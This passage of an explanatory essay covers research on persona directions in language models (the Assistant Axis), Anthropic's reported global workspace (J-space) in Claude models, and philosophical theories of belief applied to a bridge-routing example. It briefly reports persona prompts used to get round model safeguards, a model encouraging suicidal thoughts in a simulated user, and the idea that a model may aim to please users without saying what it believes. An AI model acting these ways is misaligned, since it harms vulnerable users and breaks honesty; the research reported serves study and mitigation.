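Chalmers also argues that the thing we talk to is a virtual entity tied to a conversation's thread of memory, rather than the abstract model or a particular piece of hardware. The philosopher Jonathan Birch says the impression of a lasting conversational partner is an illusion, a claim that *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* disputes. Anyone who wants to map a network onto the assistant has to take a side, at least provisionally. If the assistant is tied to the thread, the detailed side of the map has to include the stored conversation and the activations at every turn, because a single run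 of the network would cover only a moment of the conversation.

### Directions for personas

Researchers have begun to look for what inside a network determines which character it plays. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) prompted three models to play 275 roles, including a consultant, a ghost and a jester. For each role they collected 1,200 answers to questions such as how to view people who take credit for others' work. They averaged the activations over the answers in which the model took on the role, then compared each role's average with the average for the model's normal answers.

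The main dimension along which the roles differed was similar in all three models. Fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts were at one end, and reviewers and consultants were at the other. The models' normal answers lay very close to the consultants' end, but somewhere in the middle on the other main dimensions. The researchers defined the Assistant Axis as the average for normal answers minus the average for all fully played roles.

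This evidence comes from reading activations, as a probe does. Reading activations also showed that a model drifts away from the Assistant end when users are emotionally vulnerable or press it to reflect on its own workings, but stays at that end when they ask for help with code. The researchers also took a version of Gemma from before assistant training and gave it answers written by the trained version. The main dimensions were almost the same. Because that earlier version was reading other characters' words, this suggests that it could represent the difference between the characters but doesn't show that it could play them.

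Adding a multiple of the axis at a middle layer, at every token, changed which character the model played. A small push away from the Assistant end made models more likely to take on a role completely instead of presenting themselves as an AI doing that job. A larger push often produced a mystical, theatrical style. Pushes along the axis also changed how often users could get round a model's safeguards by giving it a persona.

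Lu and colleagues also tried capping, which changes the activations only when they leave a normal range along the axis. If the bottom of the normal range were 5 and the value fell to 2, capping would raise it to 5 without changing the activations in any other direction. This reduced harmful and bizarre answers without making the models less capable. In one conversation, Llama drifted into encouraging suicidal thoughts in a simulated user, and capping mitigated this.

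So steering the model along the axis changes its behaviour in ways that fit the axis's label. But a position on the axis measures how much the model resembles its usual assistant, not what that assistant believes. Steering is also not an interchange intervention. That would take the value from a run in which the model was playing, for example, a pirate, and would need a coarse model to predict the particular answer that should result.

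### A map onto the assistant's psychology

Such a coarse model could start with four variables: who is speaking, what the assistant believes about baking temperatures, what it wants, and what it says. When the assistant is speaking as itself, the first three determine its advice. When it plays a villain who ruins cakes, the villain's aims determine the advice, but the assistant's own belief should stay the same, so it should recommend 350°F again after the role-play ends. Swapping the assistant's belief should change its advice but not its answer about what Anna thinks the temperature is.

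The existing experiments test some of these relations separately, mostly in different models.

| Relation the map has to preserve | Closest evidence |
|---|---|
| Who is speaking affects what the model says | Steering and capping along the Assistant Axis |
| A character's belief stays separate from the facts | Swaps of the belief and reality routers, within a story |
| The assistant's belief affects its inferences and advice | Tests of behaviour after training on false facts |
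| The assistant's beliefs and wants combine to produce actions | Tests of behaviour after training on what earns reward |
| The same beliefs persist from turn to turn | Challenges to implanted facts, without locating a state |

Truth directions don't fill the gap in the third row, because they concern whether a statement is true, not whether the assistant in particular accepts it. The match would also have to hold for the whole conversation. Doyle's homomorphism covers every state, but a description of the assistant doesn't cover the states a model enters when it drifts into another persona, so the map would be partial at best.

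Researchers could investigate whose beliefs these are by having a model play a medieval physician and swapping the activations that select the speaker, while looking for any record of how blood moves round the body. If the record changed with the speaker, each character would have its own beliefs inside the network. If the record stayed the same and only its use changed, the network would have one store of facts shared by all its characters, with something like the router in Anna's story determining what each of them said.

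## A global workspace reported inside language models

A coarse description can also describe how a whole mind is organised, which is what Doyle meant by a psychology. Global workspace theory is a well-known example from neuroscience. In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic reported that language models contain something much like the workspace the theory proposes.

### The theory

Bernard Baars proposed global workspace theory in 1988. It describes the brain as a collection of specialised processors, for functions such as vision, language and movement, that work quickly, in parallel and mostly in isolation. A shared workspace of limited capacity holds some of their results and broadcasts them to all the processors. Someone who notices a wasp can therefore name it, back away from it and remember being stung. Information that never enters the workspace can still guide behaviour, but only through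 the processors that already have it.

Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and Jean-Pierre Changeux later developed a version of the theory in which neurons with long connections carry the broadcast. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues describe how information enters the workspace in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). About a quarter of a second after a strong enough stimulus, brain activity jumps to a sustained, widespread state, which they call ignition. A stimulus at the threshold causes this jump on only some trials. Entry is also competitive, so people absorbed in one task can miss a person in a gorilla suit.

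### Finding the words a model is ready to use

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) starts with the part of global workspace theory that is easiest to test, that people can report what is in the workspace. The Anthropic researchers looked for activations that make a model more likely to say a particular word, now or later. They mainly studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, repeated key results on Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and used Opus 4.6 for some analyses.

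Their method, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change to the activations at one layer and token would change the final layer's activations at that token and later ones. These rates of change form a matrix, the Jacobian. It differs from one context to another, so they averaged it over token positions and a thousand passages of text:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

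Here h with subscripts ℓ and t is the activation vector at layer ℓ and token t. Multiplying a layer's activations by this matrix, and then by the weights the model uses to score possible next tokens, gives a ranked list of words. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list in the middle layers includes "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

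Each token in the vocabulary has a direction at each layer, called a J-lens vector. There are more of these vectors than dimensions, so some combination of them could produce almost any activations. The *J-space* contains only sums of a few J-lens vectors, typically no more than 25, with no negative weights. It would include activations made of "spider", "legs" and "eight", but not a mixture of thousands of words.

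To test whether a model uses a word's vector, the researchers swap its coordinate with another word's. If the activations measure 3 along "spider" and 0.5 along "ant", they become 0.5 and 3, and everything at right angles to both vectors stays the same. Unlike an interchange intervention, the swap takes its new values from the same run rather than from a source input. If the model uses these vectors, it should now answer the spider question with the answer for an ant.

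### Report and reasoning

When Sonnet 4.5 had selected a sport and was about to name soccer, replacing the lens direction for "soccer" with the one for "rugby" made it name rugby. This result was almost guaranteed, because the lens selects directions for their effect on the model's output. A more informative experiment took a concept's ordinary representation, found by averaging activations, and split it into a J-space part and a remainder. The J-space part held only 6–7% of the variance, but swapping it put the intended word among the top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when the remainder was swapped. This is interventional evidence, but a network with a separate channel for possible outputs and no workspace would presumably give the same result.

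The reasoning experiments are harder to explain that way. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6, and similar swaps on 50 two-step questions succeeded 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 and 54% in Haiku 4.5. The "ant" vector might contain some of the answer "6", which would make the match spurious. Gurnee and colleagues therefore also swapped the answers directly, and found that swapping the intermediate words took effect about 17% earlier in the layers, as expected if the model identifies the animal before counting its legs.

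The researchers also found representations of the intermediate concepts without using the lens. Swapping the J-space part of these representations changed the answer on 61% of 90 questions. Swapping the remainder changed it on 28%, and on only 6% when the researchers held the concept's J-space coordinates at their original values. The model's reasoning evidently depends on the J-space part. But a network could pass this test with a connection from "spider" to "eight" that no other process uses, whereas the theory requires a value that many processes can read.

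Gurnee and colleagues tested for a shared format by making the same exchange under different questions. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the answers about the capital, language and continent to match. Across 16 kinds of question, 76 of 192 exchanges succeeded at normal strength and 101 at double strength. At normal strength, 42 of the 48 country exchanges succeeded, but none of the 48 number exchanges did. This is good interventional evidence of a shared format for countries and much weaker evidence of a general one. A shared format also doesn't require a limited store, since a network could write every concept in that format and have room for all of them at once.

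### Control and selectivity

People can also deliberately bring something to mind. When the researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, "orange" ranked first in the lens readout. The experiment only changed the prompt and read the activations, so it doesn't show that the model used the concept. Merely mentioning a concept had nearly as much effect as asking the model to focus on it, which suggests that much of the result is ordinary priming. But calling the concept irrelevant reduced its presence well below that level, which priming alone would not predict.

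Selectivity makes the theory easier to falsify because it predicts that some interventions will have no effect. In one experiment, the model read a Spanish passage and the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" across the tokens of the question. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model switched its answer from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. However, a network without a workspace might also continue in Spanish, because the passage was still full of Spanish words.

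Line lengths make a better test. The model broke lines at about the right column with no character count in the J-space, and changing any such count had no effect. When asked for the count, the model brought the number into the J-space, and swapping it for another number changed the answer. The same information can therefore be used with or without the J-space, but this doesn't show that many processes share the route through it.

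The researchers also deleted the ten strongest J-lens vectors at every token, except those for words the model was about to say. When they did this across the widest range of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell to nearly zero, while performance on sentiment classification and multiple-choice questions barely declined. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a task could be defined as automatic if the model can still do it after such deletions. Zvi, in *No Space Like J-Space*, an otherwise enthusiastic review, notes that the paper gives no other exact definition. Under this definition, it would be true by definition that automatic tasks don't need the J-space.

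### Layers, capacity and broadcast

The J-space carries persistent, abstract content from about 38% to 92% of the way through the network's layers. Earlier readouts are mostly noise, and later ones mostly show the next token. These findings come from measuring weights and activations without intervening on them, and any network that turns words into concepts and back into words might show the same three stages. The lens may also miss content in early layers that the model could report.

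To look for ignition, the researchers blended the input codes of two countries in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". Early activations followed the proportions of the blend. From about layer 38, they lay close to one country or the other and switched abruptly between them. With evenly balanced blends, some sentences settled on one country and some on the other, as in human experiments at the threshold of perception. But activations outside the J-space eventually did the same, though a little less sharply. An ordinary network that sorts its inputs into categories could also do this, and there were no separate processors competing for access.

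The workspace has limited capacity by at least one measure. Around 25 J-lens vectors were active at a time, and they explained no more than 10% of the variance in the activations. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words read so far were present across the workspace layers, and only one or two in any single layer. When the words were related, nearly all 80 appeared within the first few words of the list, including ones the model had not yet read. Many active vectors can therefore represent a single idea.

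These are readings of activations too, and the six-word figure may not reflect a bottleneck. A transformer can attend to earlier tokens at any point, so it has little need to represent the whole list at once. Tests that gave the model two tasks at once are more informative. When it copied a sentence while thinking about two concepts, the concepts appeared at the same token about as often as chance predicts. When an arithmetic problem replaced one concept, the other concept and the answer rarely appeared together, and the share of trials in which the answer appeared prominently fell from 95% to 72%. This suggests some competition, but two separate processes that share a few components could also interfere with each other.

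To test for broadcast, Gurnee and colleagues measured how strongly each feed-forward block responds to different directions. In the workspace layers, the blocks responded up to about ten times as strongly to J-lens vectors as to random directions. This calculation uses only the weights, and part of the difference may come from choosing vectors that have large effects on the output. They found stronger evidence by switching off the 1% of attention heads in these layers that best relay J-lens vectors between tokens. The model then reported concepts injected into its activations 9% of the time, down from 54%, while switching off random heads did not lower the rate. Next-token predictions changed at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for random heads. A network with a shared format but no capacity limit could also have such heads.

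### What a full mapping would need

The experiments use interventions to test some relations in the theory, but they don't establish a causal abstraction. That would require a simple causal model that matches the network under corresponding interventions, and nobody has written down such a model of the whole workspace for Claude.

| Part of the theory | Counterpart in the model | Closest test |
|---|---|---|
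| Specialised processors | None identified as separate parts | None |
| Competition to enter | Mechanism unknown | Blended inputs and paired tasks |
| Contents of the workspace | Active J-lens vectors | Exchanges and deletions |
| Broadcast to other processes | Later layers and some attention heads | One exchange under many questions; switching off heads |
| Feedback that sustains the contents | None within a single run | None |

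The evidence is strongest for the transition from the contents of the workspace to the model's answers. Gurnee and colleagues say they don't know what causes a representation to enter the workspace. The lens lists concepts without showing how they are related, so it cannot distinguish "the spider ate the ant" from "the ant ate the spider".

A minimal causal model might have two processors, each proposing an item with a certain strength. The workspace would hold the stronger item, and two other processes would read it. If one processor proposed "wasp" at strength 0.7 and the other "phone" at 0.4, the workspace would hold "wasp". Replacing the strength of "wasp" with a value of 0.2 from another run should put "phone" in the workspace instead and change what both readers do. To run that test on a language model, researchers would have to find the two proposals and their strengths. They would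 also need coordinates that separate the workspace from everything else, and the J-space is not a fixed block of coordinates.

### Replies from other researchers

Anthropic invited outside commentary before publication. In the first draft of their commentary, Dehaene and Naccache objected that the paper had not shown ignition and that 25 concepts was far more than the three or four items usually attributed to human working memory. Anthropic responded with the blended-input experiments and further analyses of capacity. Dehaene and Naccache think these results point to a system with limited capacity, but they still say that ignition "remains to be fully demonstrated".

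They also suggested tests that psychologists use on people. In one, a sentence about croissants and the Louvre implies France, and the model is told to name either that country or a different one. Deleting the "France" vector in the early workspace layers hardly affected the model's ability to name France when asked to, but made it about five times as likely to say "France" when it was supposed to name another country. In humans, avoiding a primed answer is a mark of conscious control, so this result is a closer parallel with humans than the model's ability to report a word.

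Another difference is that loops between brain regions sustain the human workspace, whereas a transformer passes information through its layers once for each token. Dehaene and Naccache think that successive layers, and the tokens a model writes and then reads, may partly make up for this. Gurnee and colleagues make a similar argument but don't know whether the difference affects any of global workspace theory's predictions about function.

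The researchers released code for the lens, so people outside Anthropic can try to replicate the findings. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, replicated some of them on an open-weight model, and the commentary includes his results.

The Intrinsic Perspective's *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness* calls the J-space an unfalsifiable way to track consciousness. It also objects that experiments on language models are hard to control and that the J-space paper seems unlikely to go through peer review. The claims about function are falsifiable, because the exchanges could have failed, and those for numbers did. The charge of unfalsifiability is stronger against anyone who treats the J-space as a measure of experience.

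### Availability and experience

Gurnee and colleagues use the term "access consciousness" for information that is available for reasoning, speech and action. They take no position on whether access consciousness comes with subjective experience. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an explainer on the method, concludes that the results do not show whether language models have such experience.

When the researchers deleted J-space contents, a model's description of its stream of consciousness became detached and mechanical. So did its description of another person opening a letter from someone they had not heard from in years. The J-space therefore seems to support vivid writing about experience in general, so this result is poor evidence that the model has experiences.

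In the same set of commentaries, Patrick Butlin and three co-authors call the findings the most significant evidence of consciousness in language models that mechanistic interpretability has produced. They remain very uncertain whether the models have experiences, and they have doubts about parts of the case for a workspace.

Dehaene and Naccache hold that being conscious of something is the same as having it in the workspace, so a complete match between Claude and their theory would mean that Claude is conscious. They don't claim a complete match, and point out that Claude has no body and no lasting memory of its conversations. They also expect some critics to argue that the theory must be wrong, because Claude has a workspace and obviously has no experience.

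## What a belief requires beyond a matching map

Philosophers also disagree about whether a complete match could show that a network has beliefs.

Suppose a delivery firm uses a language model to direct its vans across a river. The model receives a notice that North Bridge is closed for repairs, and when a driver asks about the bridge, it replies that the bridge is closed. Researchers find a state in its activations, C, that takes one value after notices of closure and another after notices that the bridge is open. When they copy the value of C from a run with an "open" notice into this run, the model replies that the bridge is open. The description "it records whether the bridge is closed" has passed a test. Philosophers have given at least five answers to what else, if anything, the model needs in order to believe that the bridge is closed.

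### Belief as a pattern in behaviour

On one view, the researchers didn't need to find C. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, argues that a system has beliefs if people can reliably predict its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent. He calls this strategy the intentional stance. Someone taking the physical stance instead predicts from an object's physical make-up, and someone taking the design stance assumes that the object will work as designed, as when they check an alarm clock's settings to see when it will ring.

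1. Decide to treat the system as a rational agent.
2. Work out what it ought to believe, given its situation and what it has encountered.
3. Work out what it ought to want.
4. Predict that it will pursue those wants in the light of those beliefs.

The delivery model has received the notice, so it ought to believe that the bridge is closed. Its job is to get vans across the river, so we can predict that it will send them through the tunnel. If many varied predictions of this kind succeed, and the most predictive interpretation of the model includes the belief that the bridge is closed, then the model has that belief. Behaviour is the only evidence needed, but a single answer to a driver would be far too little.

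One might object that beliefs would then exist only in the observer's interpretation. Dennett replies with a story about Martians, adapted from an objection by the philosopher Robert Nozick. The Martians can predict everything people do from physics alone, including the exact finger movements a stockbroker makes to phone in an order for 500 shares of General Motors. But countless other movements, by this broker or another, would have had the same effect on the market. Martians who don't see this have missed a real pattern, even though all their predictions are correct.

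He also denies that his view turns everything into a believer. A lectern behaves as if it believed it stood at the centre of the civilised world and wanted to stay there, but ascribing that belief and desire to it gives us no new predictions, because we already knew it would stay put.

Goldstein and Levinstein apply this approach to language models and find that instability may be the most serious problem. Rewording a question slightly can change a model's behaviour so much that no single set of goals seems to explain it. In reply, they suggest that each conversation might involve a separate agent with its own beliefs, or that the model might have one stable aim, such as pleasing the user, and not always say what it believes. Programming agents offer better evidence of beliefs and desires because they divide a goal into parts, run tests and change their plans when something fails. However,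 users set these agents' goals, and each session starts without memories of earlier ones.

Dispositionalism is a closely related view. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) describes its usual form, on which someone who believes P is disposed to act in ways that would satisfy her desires if P were true. An old objection to explaining beliefs by behaviour is that behaviour also depends on desires. For example, someone who believes that the bridge is closed will take the tunnel only if she wants to cross the river. Dispositionalists such as Robert Stalnaker accept this and answer the objection by defining belief and desire together.

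Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that "language agents" already have beliefs. These are programs that store their observations and plans as sentences in a file and use a language model to decide what to do. One such agent in a simulated town had the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. It invited every resident and asked them what activities they would like. It would be hard to explain what these conversations had in common without attributing that goal to the agent.

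The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel defends a more demanding dispositionalism that also counts dispositions to think and feel. Someone who believes that the bridge is closed might infer that the tunnel will be busy and feel surprised to see a bus on the bridge. According to Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, Schwitzgebel would count a model that acted and reasoned correctly but felt nothing as a borderline believer. They prefer not to make feelings a requirement for belief, since we could plausibly know that visiting aliens had beliefs without knowing whether they were conscious.

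### Block's lookup table

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block describes a machine meant to show that no pattern of behaviour is enough for intelligence. Programmers list every conversation that can be typed in an hour and in which one party's replies make sense. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one and types its second sentence. When the person replies, the machine searches for conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on.

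Block's machine would converse as sensibly as Aunt Bertha, but he says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". It could tell a driver that North Bridge is closed and recommend the tunnel, because a programmer had already thought of those replies. Block's argument is about intelligence, but the case is equally a problem for the view that behaviour is enough for belief.

Block accepts that Martians who process information very differently from humans could be intelligent. He rules out only systems that echo someone else's thinking. He compares the machine to Jones, who plays chess against two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. Jones seems to play brilliantly, but the grandmasters come up with all his moves.

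Nobody could build the machine. If people had just a thousand possible remarks at each turn, ten turns would require 10³⁰ branches. Dennett similarly argues that because adding abilities to a machine tends to multiply its internal complexity, the brain must have some compact and extendable way of representing things. In practice, varied and sensible behaviour is therefore good evidence of a rich internal organisation. But behaviour still doesn't work as a definition of belief, because a definition should also be correct for imaginary cases.

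Dennett separates two claims that people often conflate. The first, which he considers beyond doubt, is that beliefs and desires describe a real pattern in behaviour. The second is that a matching pattern inside the brain produces that behaviour. He expects some version of the second claim to prove correct, but says the main argument for it is that nobody has worked out a plausible alternative. Causal abstraction tests for a matching internal pattern. If researchers had found nothing like C, Dennett could still say that the delivery model believed the bridge was closed.

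### The whole causal role

Functionalists disagree, because they define a mental state by its causes and effects, including its effects on other mental states. They therefore think a system's mental states depend on its internal organisation, regardless of what it is made of.

Putnam held this view in the 1960s, long before his argument about rocks. In the simplest version, which Block describes in *Troubles with Functionalism*, a mental state is a state in a machine table like the one for Doyle's soda machine. David Lewis started instead from everyday truisms about the mind, for example that people who want to cross a river and believe the bridge is closed look for another route. He replaced each mental term in these truisms with a blank and took mental states to be whatever states fill the blanks. He allowed some of the truisms to be false, so the states need not fit all of them.

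The machine-table version of functionalism does not exclude the lookup machine, even though functionalism's main attraction is that it seems to exclude machines that only repeat stored answers without excluding Martians. Suppose that Aunt Bertha follows a machine table, and that the programmers used it to work out and list one reply to each possible remark. The machine's state is its place in the conversation, and we can map each place to the state that Bertha would be in at that point. Another remark then moves the machine to a place that maps to Bertha's next state, and both give the same reply. Until the list runs out, this map is a homomorphism onto the states that she could reach, so the machine realises that part of her psychology.

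Functionalists can respond as Chalmers did to the example of a rock with a clock and a dial, by requiring separate parts for separate beliefs and desires. The machine does not meet this requirement, because its only internal state is its place in the list. It could meet the requirement only if researchers were free to use an alignment map to invent the parts.

A functionalist would therefore want to see C combine with goals. Suppose the delivery model also helps a photographer who wants a picture of the bridge without traffic.

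| Value of C | Goal | Plan |
|---|---|---|
| closed | get a van across | take the tunnel |
| open | get a van across | take the bridge |
| closed | photograph the empty bridge | go to the bridge |
| open | photograph the empty bridge | wait |

Changing C from "closed" to "open" should send the van to the bridge but keep the photographer away from it. As in the equality task, an unused link that pushed towards only one answer would fail this test.

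C should also respond to evidence. The philosopher Grace Helton argues that a state is a belief only if its holder can change it in response to strong counter-evidence. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models can do this even though their weights stay fixed after training, because they can learn from what they read within a conversation. So if the model reads a notice that the bridge has reopened, C should change, along with every plan that depends on it. If a map of the whole role passed all such tests, a functionalist would accept that the model had the belief.

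The standard objection is that something could have the right organisation and no mind. Block imagines a body that looks and acts like a person's but contains a crowd of tiny people who together simulate the organisation of a human mind. Some functionalists reply that if a friend turned out to be like this, they would still regard her as intelligent, because hidden differences that never affect behaviour can't matter. Block thinks his lookup machine refutes this reply, because it is a case where such differences do matter.

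But functionalists can accept that hidden differences sometimes matter, and say that the crowd carries out the right roles while the lookup machine doesn't. That leaves the intuition that a crowd could not add up to a mind. The intuition is strong when the question is whether the body feels pain, and much weaker when the question is whether the body has registered that a bridge is closed.

### Content and the possibility of error

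The internal organisation of a system may not determine what its states are about. Dennett gives the example of a thermostat. If it controls a boiler, we might say that one of its states is the belief that the room is too cold. But if we connect the same mechanism to a water tank, it regulates the water level, although nothing inside it has changed.

Suppose engineers improve the thermostat so that it can recognise shivering people, infer that Winnipeg is cold in December, and buy fuel from the cheapest dealer. With each addition, there are fewer other jobs it could do without being reorganised. In Dennett's view, a rich enough organisation allows only one interpretation in practice, though never in principle, and which boiler the thermostat's beliefs are about depends on which boiler it controls. So two identical delivery models in different towns could have beliefs about different North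 Bridges, although on Doyle's narrow reading they would realise exactly the same psychology.

Jacqueline Harding proposed three criteria for saying that a state represents a property. Geiger, Harding and Icard summarise them as follows, for a state R, a property P and a given task:

- **Information**: R carries information about P.
- **Use**: the system uses that information to perform the task.
- **Misrepresentation**: it is possible for R to misrepresent P.

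Harding developed these criteria for linguistic properties, such as whether a noun is singular or plural. Herrmann and Levinstein, whose standards for belief overlap with hers, consider the last criterion redundant for their purposes.

C seems to meet all three requirements. It varies with whether the bridge is closed, and the swap showed that the model uses it. If researchers set C to "open" after a notice of closure, the model will send a van to the closed bridge, which looks like the result of a misrepresentation.

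C can carry information about bridges as well as notices. Goldstein and Levinstein defend this kind of claim by pointing out that texts about things usually have those things among their causes. Information also doesn't have to flow directly from cause to effect. Falling air pressure causes both a barometer's reading and a storm, though neither causes the other. Similarly, an engineer's order can cause both today's notice and tomorrow's barrier, so C can carry information about a closure that hasn't happened yet.

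The possibility of misrepresentation is harder to establish when a network doesn't quite match the algorithm. Suppose the researchers try 100 notices. Forty close the bridge to vehicles, 57 say it is fully open, and three close only the footpath. C takes the value "closed" for the footpath notices too, and the model needlessly sends vans through the tunnel. There are two ways to describe this:

- C represents whether the bridge is closed to vehicles, and it misrepresents the three footpath notices.
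- C represents whether any part of the bridge is closed, and it is always correct. The model follows a rule of avoiding the bridge whenever any part is closed.

Interchange interventions favour the any-closure description. There are 10,000 ordered pairs of notices, and we can assume that after each swap, the van's route depends only on the value of C from the source. The any-closure description predicts every route correctly, so it scores 100%. The vehicle-closure description wrongly predicts that the van will take the bridge whenever the source is a footpath notice. This happens in 3 × 100 = 300 pairs, so that description scores 97%.

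Researchers could remove almost any such error by choosing a variable that matches whatever the network does. Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that, strictly speaking, a network implements the algorithm that matches it perfectly. They conclude that misrepresentation seems to depend on being able to prefer a description over others that may be more accurate.

They suggest two reasons for such a preference. The larger system might treat the network's output as a mistake and tend to correct it. If complaints from drivers led the model to stop avoiding the bridge because of footpath closures, the vehicle-closure description would at least be an ideal the model was moving towards. A simpler algorithm might also be more useful for prediction, but here the two descriptions are about equally simple.

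The philosopher Jerry Fodor proposed another test, based on which causes of a thought depend on which others. A painted mule can make someone think of a zebra only because zebras do, but zebras would still prompt that thought if painted mules didn't, so the thought is about zebras. For the delivery model, researchers could try to edit the weights so that C no longer responds to vehicle closures, see whether it also stops responding to footpath closures, and then try the reverse. If only the first edit stopped both responses, C would represent vehicle closures by this test. But if C responds to both kinds of notice because they contain the word "closed", either edit might stop both responses and leave the question open.

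### New cases and further training

A different approach is to ask which description helps predict what the system will do in new situations. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite the philosopher Nicholas Shea's view that we should attribute representations only when they are pivotal to how a system generalises. They consider this sensible, at least when the aim is to predict unfamiliar cases. They also think a state's causal role alone isn't enough for explanations that cover further learning. Their subject is representation and computation, so applying these standards to belief is a further step.

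An experiment by Nanda and colleagues, which Goldstein and Levinstein describe, shows the appeal of the approach. The researchers trained a network on modular addition, in which sums wrap round as they do on a clock. At first the network memorised its training problems, so it got all of them right but did badly on others. After 10,000 passes through the training data, it had high accuracy on the new problems too. It had learned to place numbers on a circle and add them there, and it then lost its memorised answers. The network would give the same answers to the training problems before and after the change, but saying that it adds explains its success on them only after the change.

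This approach gives a clearer reason to exclude Block's lookup machine. If a programmer corrects one of the machine's replies about North Bridge, its other replies stay the same. But someone who learns that the bridge has reopened can also revise her beliefs about the tunnel, the buses and her commute time.

Shea also holds that correct representations explain successful behaviour and incorrect ones explain failure. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, objects that a man who always holds his map of Toronto the wrong way round reliably gets lost, but still has a map. Similarly, the delivery model might represent closures accurately but have a faulty planner that sends every van to the barrier.

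Yetman therefore requires only that the representation enable robust behaviour, meaning behaviour that survives small changes in conditions. He borrows Shea's example of a squirrel that reaches a bird feeder by many routes. An explanation based on its nerves and muscles would differ for each route, but attributing to the squirrel a goal and a representation of where things are explains them all. Dennett's argument about the stockbroker relies on similar reasoning, although Yetman also requires an internal state that helps cause the behaviour.

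To apply this approach to the bridge, researchers would locate C using delivery questions, then keep the same map for different problems. They could ask the model to route an ambulance, or give it a notice that uses a local nickname for the bridge. They could also train it for a new job, such as planning marathon courses, using examples with no closed bridges. If changing C then changed the planned course, the state would have carried over to something the model learned later. Jose and Stastny's experiments suggest that this isn't guaranteed, since views that a model seemed to hold deeply did not shape its later learning as expected.

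People don't always apply their beliefs consistently either. A woman who knows the bridge is closed may still drive towards it out of habit. So a single failure can't show that a belief is absent, and the approach has no precise rule for how many failures would.

The approach also makes explanations depend on what people want to know. A driver may care only about what the model will output this morning, while the firm needs to know how it will behave after its next round of training. Geiger, Harding and Icard accept this dependence for explanation, though not for implementation. Dennett says of his own view that people are free to decide whether to adopt the intentional stance, but how well it works is an objective fact. Likewise, the firm chooses which predictions it needs, but whether C supports them doesn't depend on the firm.

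### Searle's room

John Searle rejected the assumption that the right organisation could be enough. In a thought experiment from 1980, he knows no Chinese and sits in a room with a rulebook written in English. People pass him questions in Chinese. He follows the rules, which refer only to the shapes of the characters, and passes back answers that Chinese speakers find fluent. If someone asks about North Bridge, he hands over the characters for "it is closed" without knowing that the conversation is about a bridge. Searle is doing what a computer does when it runs a program, so he concludes that running a program isn't enough for understanding.

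Block also mentions a person who memorises replies in Chinese without understanding them, but he objects only to machines that echo their programmers. He accepts that a machine with its own ways of learning and solving problems could be intelligent. Searle's argument applies to any program. The rulebook could reproduce every calculation in the delivery model, including C. Searle could perform an interchange intervention by copying some numbers from another worksheet, and his answer would change from "closed" to "open" without him understanding either word.

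The best-known objection to Searle's Chinese room argument is that he is only one part of the system, and that the whole system, including the rulebook and the worksheets, might understand Chinese. Searle replied that he could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head, so that the whole system was inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. This reply assumes that a system carried out by one person can't have beliefs that the person lacks. Critics deny that, much as one might say that a network could realise a character's beliefs without holding them itself.

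Another objection is that the room needs contact with the world. Goldstein and Levinstein discuss a version of this from Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, in which a highly intelligent octopus listens in on a telegraph cable between two islands and learns to imitate one of the islanders. When someone describes a new catapult, the octopus supposedly can't understand what it is, because it knows only patterns in the messages. Goldstein and Levinstein have no strong intuition about this case. They think a capable enough octopus could form hypotheses about what lay behind the messages, as scientists do about things they can't see. They also point out that some models now process images as well as text. That might satisfy someone who thinks contact with the world is missing, but Searle replied to such proposals that signals from a camera would just be more symbols.

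Searle thought that brains produce minds through their particular physical powers, and that a machine with the same powers could also think. Because he didn't identify those powers, nobody knows how to test the delivery model for them. Swaps test only how the model is organised, so no result from them could convince him that the model believes the bridge is closed. He may still be right, but his view can't help researchers distinguish one network from another.

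### Two records of one closure

Changing the example makes the remaining disagreements easier to see. Suppose C affects only the model's statements, and a separate state, D, determines where it sends the vans. The notice sets both C and D, so the model's statements and plans agree.

| View | Does the model believe that the bridge is closed? |
|---|---|
| Dennett's | Yes, if treating it as a believer still predicts its behaviour |
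| Functionalism | Neither state fills the whole role, though both together might |
| Harding's criteria | Each state can represent the closure for its own task |
| Shea's emphasis on generalisation | It depends on how the states work in new cases |
| Searle's | The arrangement of states can't make it a believer |

Under functionalism, whether a network has a belief depends on how much of the belief's role a single state has to fill. Harding's criteria are easier to satisfy because they apply to one task at a time, but they establish a representation, which may fall short of a belief. They also require an account of what C and D are about. Geiger, Harding and Icard simplify this problem by assuming that the inputs and outputs already have meanings, so that only the states in between need explaining. For the delivery model, that would mean assuming that the notice is about North Bridge.

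Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that language models may differ so much from familiar minds that the existing concept of belief does not determine whether they have beliefs. Philosophers might then do better to ask what concept people should adopt. A firm that wanted to know whether it could trust the model's answers might choose a concept that requires a single record, since C and D could differ.

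If a driver told the model that the bridge had reopened and only C changed, the model would say that the bridge was open but still send every van through the tunnel. Dennett holds that when a system is this inconsistent, there may be no fact about exactly what it believes, so even he could not simply say that the model believes the bridge is closed.
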